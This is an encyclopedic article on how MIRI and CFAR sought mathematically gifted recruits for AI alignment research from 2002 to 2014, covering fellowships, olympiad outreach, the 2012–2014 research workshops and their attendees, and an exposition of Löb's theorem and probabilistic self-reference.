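# How MIRI and CFAR recruited mathematicians: research workshops, olympiad camps and book giveaways

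## Background: MIRI, CFAR and the search for mathematical talent before 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff study how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of MIRI, teaches reasoning skills at workshops. In the 2010s the two organisations looked for people with rare mathematical ability and tried to interest them in making AI safe. They invited mathematicians to research workshops of a week or longer, backed free summer camps for gifted school students, and ran a fellows programme. From 2019 volunteers from the same circles also gave medallists at mathematics contests copies of a Harry Potter novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder.

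Yudkowsky spoke of "Friendly AI"; the usual word now is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. He and his colleagues looked for mathematicians because they believed that nobody had a theory of how to do this, and that such a theory would require new mathematics. They already held this view, and had tried several ways of finding people, before the first research workshop met in November 2012.

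### The institute, Friendly AI and CFAR

Yudkowsky, who never attended college, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. The two had met on a mailing list for Extropians, people who looked forward to radical technological change. At first they meant to build a powerful AI themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from those years, Yudkowsky wrote that a team might develop a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, with fewer resources than he had previously thought. By 2001 he was also writing at length about the goals such a program should have.

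His concern came from an argument that Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later set out for an academic volume. They argued that humans may create AI of roughly human ability this century, and that such systems could shortly afterwards lead to others far more capable than humanity as a whole, in what they called an intelligence explosion. The goals of the early systems would then matter a great deal, because the later ones may inherit them and people may get no second chance to correct a mistake.

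In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), one of their main questions was how a program could keep rewriting its own code without ever changing its overall goal. This looked like a question for mathematicians because even a small risk of error adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a one in a thousand chance of shifting the program's goals, the chance that they stayed the same after a thousand rewrites would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. Ordinary software testing, which catches most errors, would not be enough, so designers would want something closer to a proof.

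CFAR began as part of the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, listed its spin-off among the changes under way in June 2012, so that the institute could concentrate on AI safety. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gave the fullest account of whom the institute hoped to hire. Anna Salamon, who had organised much of the institute's earlier recruiting, was one of CFAR's founders. She still directed it in 2016, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, published a profile of her project to teach "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, the recommended grant was $111,757, on the grounds that even people with very high IQs have biases that distort their judgement, which implied that mathematically gifted people needed training too.

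The Singularity Institute became MIRI at the start of 2013. That spring it announced its second research workshop and described a November 2012 gathering as "what we now call" its first.

### Olympiads and a Harry Potter novel

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, first held in 1959. Each country may send up to six contestants. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth seven points. About half win a medal, so there were fewer than 300 medallists a year in the early 2010s. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), for teams of four, began in 2012.

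IMO problems need no university mathematics, but they are hard to prepare for by rote. Daniel Selsam, who was working on a computer program intended to win a gold medal, told Quanta Magazine (2020) that a key step in many of the problems is to play around and look for patterns, and that the detailed steps of one solution don't help with the next. A medal is therefore some evidence of inventiveness as well as of training. Unlike researchers, though, contestants are given problems that someone else has chosen and knows to have a solution, and they have a time limit of hours.

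*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is Yudkowsky's retelling of the Harry Potter story, in which Harry has learnt scientific method and probability from an Oxford professor. Yudkowsky published its 122 chapters, more than 600,000 words in total, free online from February 2010 to March 2015. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, he said that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said he could explain Bayes's rule with diagrams, but had to write a story to make readers feel what it is like to use it.

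In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser (2012) called the novel one of the institute's best tools for reaching mathematicians and computer scientists, because a surprisingly large share of people in university departments were reading it. His staff were working out the cost of printing the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and sending them to leading departments. He gave no count of readers and was presumably relying on people who had written to the institute or met its staff, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The claim still shaped what people around the institute tried later.

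### How the institute looked for people, 2002–2011

Yudkowsky wrote *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer* around 2002 for people who hoped to join the team that would write the final program. Years later, one reader complained that Yudkowsky had spent several pages explaining that the world's best programmers might not be good enough, then added that the team would probably work in Java, a language widely used for business software. Yudkowsky replied that he had wanted something fast, well tested and safer than the alternatives, and that in 2002 he expected to start coding within a few years. Another reader, trying to guess the standard, thought of Reid Barton, the first student to win four gold medals at the IMO.

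The notice put people off. According to a later account from the institute's side, more than one brilliant and capable person had not written to the institute because they doubted they were good enough. Several readers had concluded that it wanted only donors and geniuses. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the notice only for the final programming team, and agreed that it needed updating. He also said that an applicant who wrote to him personally would do well to mention the International Math Olympiad.

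In November 2005 Michael Vassar, later the institute's president, asked whether anyone had tried outreach to prodigies or former prodigies. He posted the question to a mailing list for people interested in the institute's ideas. A sceptic replied in the thread *Re: the ways of child prodigies* that the best indicator of an adult's expertise is expertise as an adult, and asked why anyone would invest in the strategy. A similar exchange about the olympiads took place in 2012.

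The internships and visiting fellowships that Salamon ran were more open. In spring 2009 she posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* on Less Wrong, the online forum Yudkowsky had started for discussing rationality. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" headed her list of useful traits, but applicants needed only one trait from the list, which also included a record of publishing academic papers and knowledge of how to apply for grants. Fifteen people from the forum spent that summer in a large house in Santa Clara, California. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) then opened the programme to applicants all year round. Fellows received room, board and airfare but no other stipend. By May 2010 they could stay for between a week and three months. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), Salamon told readers not to be intimidated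 and to err on the side of applying, a marked change of tone from the 2002 notice.

The fellows were a mixed group. *Travel diary, days 38-47*, by the blogger xuenay, describes a long-time fellow, Mike Blume, as a doctoral student in experimental particle physics who had been looking after the institute's computers while interning at a startup. Yudkowsky took no part in the programme. Karnofsky recorded that in early 2011 the fellows were trying to model "friendliness" and thinking about why humans see no signs of alien civilisations. Murray added that they were also trying to formalise a new decision theory. The programme cost about $15,000 a month. Murray called it mostly a way to bring interesting people to the institute for a few months, and said it had almost paid for itself in donations. Nobody in that conversation claimed it had produced a research team. Murray closed the programme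 at the end of March 2011 and planned a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp" for the summer.

Some of the most technical work of the period came from volunteers who had not been through any programme. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, and the volunteers who discussed it online kept returning to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Standard causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed. But if the predictor is right with probability p, people who take only the second box receive p × $1,000,000 on average, and people who take both receive (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box pays better whenever p exceeds 0.5005. The AI researcher Gary Drescher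 had defended taking one box in his book *Good and Real* (2006). The institute cared about the problem because a program that other programs can read and predict is in this position all the time.

Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, proposed what became Updateless Decision Theory on Less Wrong in 2009. His agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, by its expected value under the agent's original beliefs, rather than updating on what it sees and then picking the best act. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails and updated on it has no reason to pay. The updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying has an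 expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Vladimir Slepnev, another regular on the forum, then expressed the idea in formal logic. He treated the world as a computer program that contains the agent as a subprogram. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I output this act, the world's value comes out as that number", and outputs the act with the highest proven number. This turned an argument about rational choice into a question about what formal systems can prove, which logicians could work on. The institute's best source of technical ideas before 2012 was people like these contributors, who had found the forum without being recruited.

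### The case for recruiting mathematicians

By June 2012, Muehlhauser had used posts on how donations could reduce AI risk to set out a full argument for seeking mathematicians in particular. The parts of that argument were older and came from several people.

The search for mathematical talent began without a theory. In *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems from the same year, Muehlhauser called his list a "first step". He thought he had probably stated all of the problems poorly, and admitted that they were still at a very high level of description. Few people disputed this, but it made recruiting difficult, because mathematicians prefer problems that already have a precise form. Muehlhauser wanted money to write a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, which might attract people who cared nothing for AI risk. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy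 (2013), Yudkowsky still needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, and was thinking of posting the first draft on Facebook.

The institute also held that theory had to come before engineering. In the conversation of February 2011, the staff described their research in decision theory and friendliness as groundwork for later work on Friendly AI. An attempt to build one might cost several million dollars a year, but it would have to wait for the right groundwork and the right team. Yudkowsky planned his own work in the same order. Around that time he told an interviewer that he meant to finish his book, study mathematics for at least a year, and work out the decision theory of self-modifying systems before turning to the program itself. He did not expect the theory to involve deep mathematics like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he gave "a sense of inadequacy"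 as his reason for studying mathematics. One reader of Muehlhauser's plan doubted that new mathematics was needed, and argued that if existing tools were enough, a generalist who knew a little about many of them might be more useful than an olympiad winner.

Another part of the argument was that a few exceptional people would do nearly all of the work. Yudkowsky had assumed this in 2002. In *Fwd: Introduction*, Corwin (2005) passed on a discussion among people who hoped to build a seed AI, one of whom, Michael Wilson, doubted the value of a large implementation team. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky recalled a lunch at which a man with his own project to build general AI turned out to be a creationist. He concluded that nobody had to pass a test before starting such a project. This implied that the institute had to filter people itself. Muehlhauser took the idea furthest in 2012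 when he wrote that the number of people on Earth who met all his criteria "may be very close to 0".

That number follows from Muehlhauser's criteria. He wanted people with mathematical skill "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" who were also trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. They had to be trustworthy because he expected most of the work to concern AI designs that would be dangerous in careless hands, and committed because a hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire them away along with what they knew. Since almost nobody had all of these traits, he proposed to create such people, whom he called "superhero mathematicians". He thought mathematical ability was the hardest trait to change, so he wanted the institute to find people who already had it, train them in AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became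 committed, choose the most altruistic and determined of those, and try them out for three months.

This ordering shaped the later programmes more than anything else did. It selects people for ability and assumes that training can supply the motivation, which gives an organisation like CFAR a place in the plan. Muehlhauser did not argue for the underlying assumption that a talented stranger is more likely to become committed than a committed person is to become talented. One reader thought that the institute should do nearly the reverse and search much more widely for intelligent people, because the two olympiad teammates whose careers he knew of were studying medicine "to make money".

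Muehlhauser wanted the recruits to be young because he thought young people are more open to radical ideas, have less invested in a career, and are better at inventing new mathematics. In response to the last claim, one reader of his post cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton. It reported that mathematicians' output peaks around the late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of its maximum, while the average quality of a contribution stays about the same at any age. The same reader then remembered having cited other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Another reader asked whether the institute would turn away the mathematical physicist Edward Witten at sixty. Muehlhauser replied that it obviously would not, and that the institute was aiming at young people but was open to older ones.

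The use of contests drew the sharpest questions. "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" one reader asked. Someone suggested that the reason was Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist who had begun working with the institute, and was told that its staff had been "IMO fetishists before we met Paul". People close to the institute had already discussed reaching students through national olympiad training camps, where they hoped former participants would put in a word for them, and through lists of children with very high scores on university entrance tests.

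Muehlhauser defended the contests by inviting readers to name a stronger predictor of raw mathematical ability than results at the IMO or the Putnam (a contest for North American undergraduates) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. One reader suggested past achievement in original research. Another replied that few teenagers have any, and that when they do, much of the credit may belong to an adviser who chose the problem and guided them, whereas contests are standardised and open to many more people. A person who had helped select students for SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers that began that August, argued that contests miss many able people but produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. Christiano seems to have added that most people at "medal-winning level" have no medal, that some medallists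 are below that level, and that he was a marginal medallist.

This is a reasonable defence of contests as a first filter for teenagers, but it gives less support to the claim that contest winners were the people the problem needed. Readers pointed out that years of practice on artificial problems don't train people in the same way as research. One repeated a Fields medallist's comparison of mathematics contests to spelling bees, since good spelling and good writing are connected but a spelling champion need not become a writer. Another, apparently Wei Dai, asked why the plan seemed to be for one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and a team of mathematicians around him, and who would catch his mistakes. If the institute could not find more than one such person, he wrote, that was reason enough not to build the team. His objection applied to the whole argument, because a problem without a theory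 may need people who can decide what the theory should be about, and olympiads don't test for that. After its first workshops, people at MIRI still listed what kinds of researchers were needed, and how mathematically and philosophically hard the work was, among the things they hoped to learn from doing it.

### The institute in 2012 and its critics

In February 2011 the institute that hoped to attract these people had four full-time employees, among them Yudkowsky on $80,000 a year and Salamon on $36,000. It spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. None of the staff had a PhD. Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic journals, and two others, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, were preparing work for a conference on artificial general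 intelligence. Yudkowsky had done most of the work on Friendly AI, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff, and had spent several years writing essays and a book, partly to attract a larger team. He was also reluctant to publish anything that might help others build a powerful AI, so outsiders had little to judge the institute by.

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He explained in the February 2011 conversation that he saw no achievements he would call impressive, meaning things many people had tried to do and few had managed, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. He argued that a group with rare insight into AI should be able to show it on something harmless, such as speech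 recognition or translation. Murray and his colleagues replied that they were working on publications, but that releasing generally useful AI techniques could work against their mission. Karnofsky doubted this. The disagreement also mattered for recruitment, because it is hard to persuade able mathematicians that an institute does good work if it cannot show them its best work.

The institute's supporters offered endorsements rather than results. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a donor, told Karnofsky in May 2011 that the head of Google's work on general AI had urged developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But Tallinn, too, wanted more insights and tools that would make AI development safer, such as hidden tripwires that shut a system down if it behaved unexpectedly (GiveWell 2011).

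Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, on Less Wrong on 11 May 2012. He wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that the work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. The institute's researchers studied agents, systems that act in the world to maximise some goal, and so they needed a theory of goals that stay fixed. Karnofsky thought that developers could instead build a "tool" AI, which would calculate the best options and show them to a person who decides, as a program that works out driving routes does. If he was right, much of the theory for which the institute wanted mathematicians addressed a problem that nobody would have to face.

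Karnofsky also questioned whether the institute's people were the right ones for the task. In the part that a reader later reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he admitted that it was hard to judge such a group without seeming to get personal. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when so much was at stake. Murray and his colleagues had already disowned that argument in 2011, but many of their supporters had not. Karnofsky (2016) later wrote that most of the supporters he met had based their case primarily on it.

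Muehlhauser read a draft, and Karnofsky quoted him as saying that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He put the point about tool AI in the second group. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that the institute was already changing. A few weeks later, in his plan for a Friendly AI team, he pointed to a strategic plan, a complete list of donors and an office where people worked together. These addressed the charge of poor management, but the complaint about the technical record needed new results, and the institute had few people to produce them. Christiano, the most involved of its outside research associates, was a graduate student at Berkeley. Yudkowsky was the only staff member among the four people the institute brought together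 for a week of mathematics that November.

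## The first research workshops, 2012–2014: format and participants

Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, met from 11 to 18 November 2012 as an experiment. They found a way to use probability to avoid some classical paradoxes of self-reference, so MIRI held six more meetings between April 2013 and May 2014. It called the series the Workshops on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, where reflection means a program's reasoning about itself or about other programs that work the same way.

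The institute had tried something similar once before, in March 2010. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Yudkowsky, Salamon, Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong held a decision theory workshop, and about a dozen others came for some of the discussions. The workshop led to a mailing list on which people outside the institute, such as Dai and Slepnev, did much of the later work on decision theory. In 2013 MIRI also invited strangers to apply.

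### Dates and themes

Most of the workshops dealt with the Löbian obstacle, named after Löb's theorem in logic. The obstacle is that an agent relying on proofs has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons the same way. MIRI called agents that can build such successors, one after another, "tiling agents". Another frequent topic was logical uncertainty, or how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Most of the remaining time went to decision theory.

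| Dates | Place | Length | People | Newcomers to the series | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 8 days | 4 | 4 | Probability and self-reference |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 22 days | 12 | 8 | Several open problems at once |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 8 | 3 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 11 | 8 | Decision theory |
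| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 7 days | 11 | 6 | Reflective agents, logical uncertainty |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 13 | 6 | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 days | 9 | 0 | Decision theory, tiling agents |

The names used for the April 2013 row come from MIRI's advance announcement, because *Research Workshops*, MIRI's summary list of past meetings, mistakenly has July's title and eight participants under April's dates. The April entry therefore includes Abram Demski, Jonathan Lee and Will Sawin, who came to Berkeley in July, and omits seven people on the announced list, including Christiano. In his review of the year, Muehlhauser gave a total of 35 different participants across the five 2013 workshops, which matches the count using the announced names rather than the 33 from the misprinted list.

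The April workshop was by far the most ambitious of the seven. Muehlhauser wanted to work on as many open problems as possible with as many people as he could gather, to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute. He planned for all twelve participants to work together for nine days and for the original four to stay another thirteen, but people came and went, and five stayed throughout. Muehlhauser was pleased enough to hold more workshops, but he made them shorter and gave each a narrower subject. He thought the July workshop produced less progress per day than April's, though he admitted that MIRI had not yet found good ways to measure research progress.

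### How people got in

The announcements for the July, September and December 2013 workshops all invited readers with "a strong mathematics background" to apply, and did not require a degree, a contest result or an interest in AI. MIRI urged people to apply even if the July dates didn't suit them, so that its staff could tell them about later workshops "long before they are announced publicly". MIRI could therefore also use the application form to build a list of mathematicians.

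MIRI publicly announced the December workshop on 24 July, nearly five months ahead (MIRI 2013), and the Oxford workshop twelve weeks ahead (MIRI 2013). The announcements named people who had already agreed to come. For the July, September (MIRI 2013) and December (MIRI) workshops, these names match the final rosters exactly. Either the workshops were already full when MIRI announced them, or MIRI added names to the posts afterwards.

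The application form went online in June 2013. By the end of the year it had brought in 227 applications, not counting spam and messages from people who plainly could not do mathematical research. MIRI's staff had not yet dealt with 47 of the applications, and had judged 60 of the other 180 promising. Of those 60 applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23, so the public call produced roughly a dozen new participants, or a third of everyone who took part in 2013.

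The rosters also list exactly 23 newcomers from July to December. This may be a coincidence, but more likely everyone new filled in the form, including people such as Dai and Slepnev whose work the institute had known for years. In that case, the other half of the 23 were acquaintances for whom the form was a formality. Muehlhauser also met people through interviews. In the second half of 2013 he published interviews with many researchers, including Benya Fallenstein of Bristol University and Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, who both went to the Oxford workshop.

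In March 2013, MIRI opened another way in by publishing a page of recommended courses for mathematicians who wanted to work with it. More people visited the page that year than the donations page, but only about a dozen wrote to MIRI about it. Nate Soares, who worked at Google, studied several of its textbooks and was ready for the December workshop, which Muehlhauser thought he could not otherwise have attended. This is only one case, but it suggests that entry depended partly on knowledge, which a determined person can acquire in a few months, whereas Muehlhauser's 2012 plan had emphasized only rare ability.

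### A week at a workshop

Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address. Seven visitors came on the first day only, including the philosopher and logician Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. Muehlhauser estimated that the tutorials introduced about 35 people, including the visitors, to problems they had not known well. Regulars such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein already knew the problems.

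After the tutorials the participants tried to solve the problems together. In July they spent about a day going through a paper in which Demski, of the University of Southern California, had proposed a way to assign probabilities to logical statements, and then looked for ways to improve his method. By the end of the week Sawin, from Princeton, had proved that the most natural improvement had a serious drawback, and Herreshoff had suggested a way to avoid it. In September the group was at an earlier stage, and spent part of the week trying to state problems in decision theory precisely enough to be solved.

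The guests seem to have worked long hours. When a staff member asked one group whether they were ready to go out to dinner, a researcher wondered what they could talk about in a restaurant without whiteboards, so they ordered delivery instead. From 2013 MIRI had a larger office in downtown Berkeley, two and a half blocks from the university campus, which Muehlhauser noted in an earlier part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) made workshops easier to host. He ran the logistics of some workshops himself to make sure they went well, and later decided he should have delegated this.

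Writing up the results was slow. Yudkowsky's paper on tiling agents, which he rewrote heavily after the April workshop, took about two months of researchers' time. MIRI had also debated whether to publish its earlier result on probability, and an insider thought one of the July results called for the same debate. In December the participants tried a new approach, writing during the workshop and in the days just after it. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* presented the seven short papers they produced, with a warning that the papers were written quickly and somewhat rough.

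John Baez, one of the guests, described the December workshop on his blog, Azimuth. Baez is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Riverside, who had worked on higher category theory and quantum gravity and had written about mathematics and physics online since 1993. Concern about climate change led him to more practical subjects in 2010, according to Muehlhauser's *John Baez on Research Tactics*. According to another blogger's note, *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014), Baez reported that the workshop had two main themes, Löb's theorem and "scientific induction in mathematics". The second means treating mathematical evidence as a scientist treats observations. For example, someone who does not know whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) should become very slightly more confident that there are each time a new,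 larger pair turns up. The participants wanted a rule for assigning probabilities that behaved this way.

MIRI asked first-time participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy they were to have come. The median answer was 8.5. The rating is high, though respondents had chosen to give up a week to attend and were replying to their hosts.

### Who came

MIRI filled 68 places across the seven workshops with 35 different people. Twenty came only once, while eight, including Yudkowsky, came at least three times and took half of the places. Yudkowsky attended all seven workshops, Christiano and Fallenstein five each, and Bárász and Herreshoff four each.

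The May 2014 workshop consisted of these eight people and Soares. MIRI (2014) announced it as a meeting of veterans, so it did not bring in new people. The earlier workshops had already filtered the participants. Two of the nine, Fallenstein and Soares, joined the staff that year, as MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) confirmed.

At their first workshop, 26 of the 35 participants listed a university or research institute as their affiliation. Five worked at Google, three were independent, and Yudkowsky was the only one from MIRI. Four were from Stanford, including one who was also at MIT, and Berkeley and Oxford had three each. The Google group illustrates the competition Muehlhauser had worried about in 2012, since able mathematicians could easily work as programmers instead.

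Location and topic both affected who attended. All six newcomers in Oxford came from European institutions, two of them from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied large risks to humanity, hosted that workshop and advertised it as a week-long maths workshop on logic, probability theory and their bearing on AI. The September workshop on decision theory drew Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, whose ideas Less Wrong readers had been discussing for years, as well as academics such as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. Philosophers were a small minority. One of them, Gregory Wheeler from Munich, came to both the Oxford and December workshops.

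Muehlhauser published figures on the 35 people who took part in 2013. Fifteen had a doctorate: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one in philosophy and computer science jointly. Three were women. Only three were assistant professors or above, and nearly all were under 30, with few publications. Baez was a clear exception, and MIRI named him when it asked donors to pay for more workshops.

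None of these figures covers mathematics contests, which is a little surprising given Muehlhauser's spirited defence of contests the year before. Christiano had an IMO silver medal, but the rosters list only names and affiliations, so they don't show how many of the others had won medals or done well in the Putnam. The participants were young and mathematically able, like the people Muehlhauser had wanted, but at the end of the year he counted doctorates, posts and publications, and found experience lacking.

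### What MIRI wanted from the workshops, and what it spent

Muehlhauser said the workshops, and the descriptions of open problems that MIRI wrote alongside them, were meant to find researchers MIRI should hire, acquaint others with its research, and make progress on the problems. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) described the aim to donors more bluntly, as recruiting "enough top-level math talent" over several years to launch a research team.

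He was satisfied with the hiring, since he expected to hire two of the participants early in 2014, and with the research. But he was disappointed that few of the many new people the workshops had reached went on to do independent work on Friendly AI. He concluded that MIRI needed more experienced guests, who would know the existing results in neighbouring fields and how to get a paper through peer review. He also thought MIRI needed to write differently, because the strong researchers he hoped to work with most often complained that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to make.

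Muehlhauser also thought that many of the problems could stand alone as ordinary questions in logic, computer science or economics, so a mathematician who cared nothing for AI risk might still solve them. He had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. Yet he wrote that the people who had contributed by far the most new ideas were those thinking explicitly about Friendly AI, because others could work all day on a closely related question that turned out to be useless for Friendly AI. If that is right, it weakens the 2012 plan to look for ability first. A workshop could show a gifted visitor an interesting problem in a week, but twenty of the 34 guests did not come back for a second one. That figure is only suggestive, since some of them may have been busy, or MIRI may not have asked them.

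Donors liked the workshops. In the summer of 2013 Tallinn and three others offered to match gifts up to $200,000, and that winter Thiel offered up to $250,000. MIRI listed more workshops among the uses for the winter money, and one supporter who had just given $10,000 commented that the workshops appeared to be producing "fantastic results". Neither the two appeals nor MIRI's review of the year gave a cost per workshop or explained who paid for the guests' travel and lodging. If every guest had stayed for the planned dates, the seven workshops would have taken up about 500 days of guests' time.

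The workshops also took a lot of staff time. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees. Four of them, including Muehlhauser, worked on operations, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio, arguing that good organisers were easier to find than people who could do the research, and that researchers should not have to spend their days planning events or raising money.

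## What the mathematicians proved at the workshops

Much of the mathematics from these workshops stems from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It limits what a reasoner that relies on proofs can establish about its own reliability. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to the participants' work on programs that build other programs, but it helped them study programs that cooperate. They also worked on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, partly in the hope of avoiding such limits.

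### Formal systems and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite series of such derivations, so a computer can check one. The participants mostly used Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to give every statement and proof a code number. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers, so PA can express the claim "there is a proof of φ in PA", which logicians write as □φ. The coding also allows self-reference. For any property PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma, and nearly every result from the workshops depends on it.

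Löb showed that PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") only when it already proves φ. This may seem surprising, since PA's users believe that whatever it proves is true. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) states the theorem for any formal system S that includes PA: whenever S proves □φ → φ, S also proves φ.

The usual proof starts by using the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose that S proves □φ → φ.

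1. If S proves L, then S proves "if L has a proof, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If S proves L, then S also proves that L has a proof, because S can check the proof step by step.
3. So if S proves L, it proves φ. S can carry out this argument itself, which means that S proves □L → □φ.
4. Combining this with □φ → φ gives a proof in S of □L → φ. But that is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
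5. S therefore proves □L as well, and from □L → φ it follows that S proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem means that a system able to prove its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A formal proof that PA is consistent therefore needs axioms that PA lacks. The simplest choice is PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

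### A language that describes its own probabilities

The four participants in November 2012 worked on a related restriction. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that an expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it had a predicate True, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence G equivalent to True("not G"), and G would be true exactly when it was false. Logicians usually respond by defining truth in a second, richer language, or by leaving some sentences undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the group's objection to the second approach, which is that many useful statements become undefined along with the paradoxes, and the language has no predicate for testing which ones.

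Christiano came to the workshop with the idea of giving sentences probabilities instead. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wrote it up as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They considered functions P that assign each sentence a number from 0 to 1. They called P coherent if models can be weighted so that P(φ) is always the weighted share of models in which φ is true. A model is a possible world in which the axioms hold and every sentence is either true or false. A coherent P gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ).

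They then added a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences could be about P itself. Nothing in the definition of coherence makes such sentences accurate. A coherent P could assign 1 to φ and also assign 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1". The group therefore required what they called the reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

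The inequalities must be strict because P cannot describe itself exactly, as Nate Soares explained in *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, an exact P assigns probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, so P(G) equals 1. If P(G) is 1, an exact P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) = 1", and therefore to G being false, so P(G) equals 0. Both cases are contradictory.

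The reflection principle avoids this by letting P be slightly uncertain about its own values. For example, let p be 0.3 and G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3".

- If P(G) were above 0.3, the principle would make P certain of "P(G) > 0.3". P would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, which isn't above 0.3.
- If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain of "P(G) < 0.3". This is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, which isn't below 0.3.
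- So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The principle then makes P certain that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, or between any closer pair of bounds around 0.3, but it never makes P certain on which side of 0.3 the value falls. P gives a probability of 0.3 to "P(G) < 0.3" and 0.7 to "P(G) ≥ 0.3".

The same argument gives P(G) = p for any p above 0 and up to 1.

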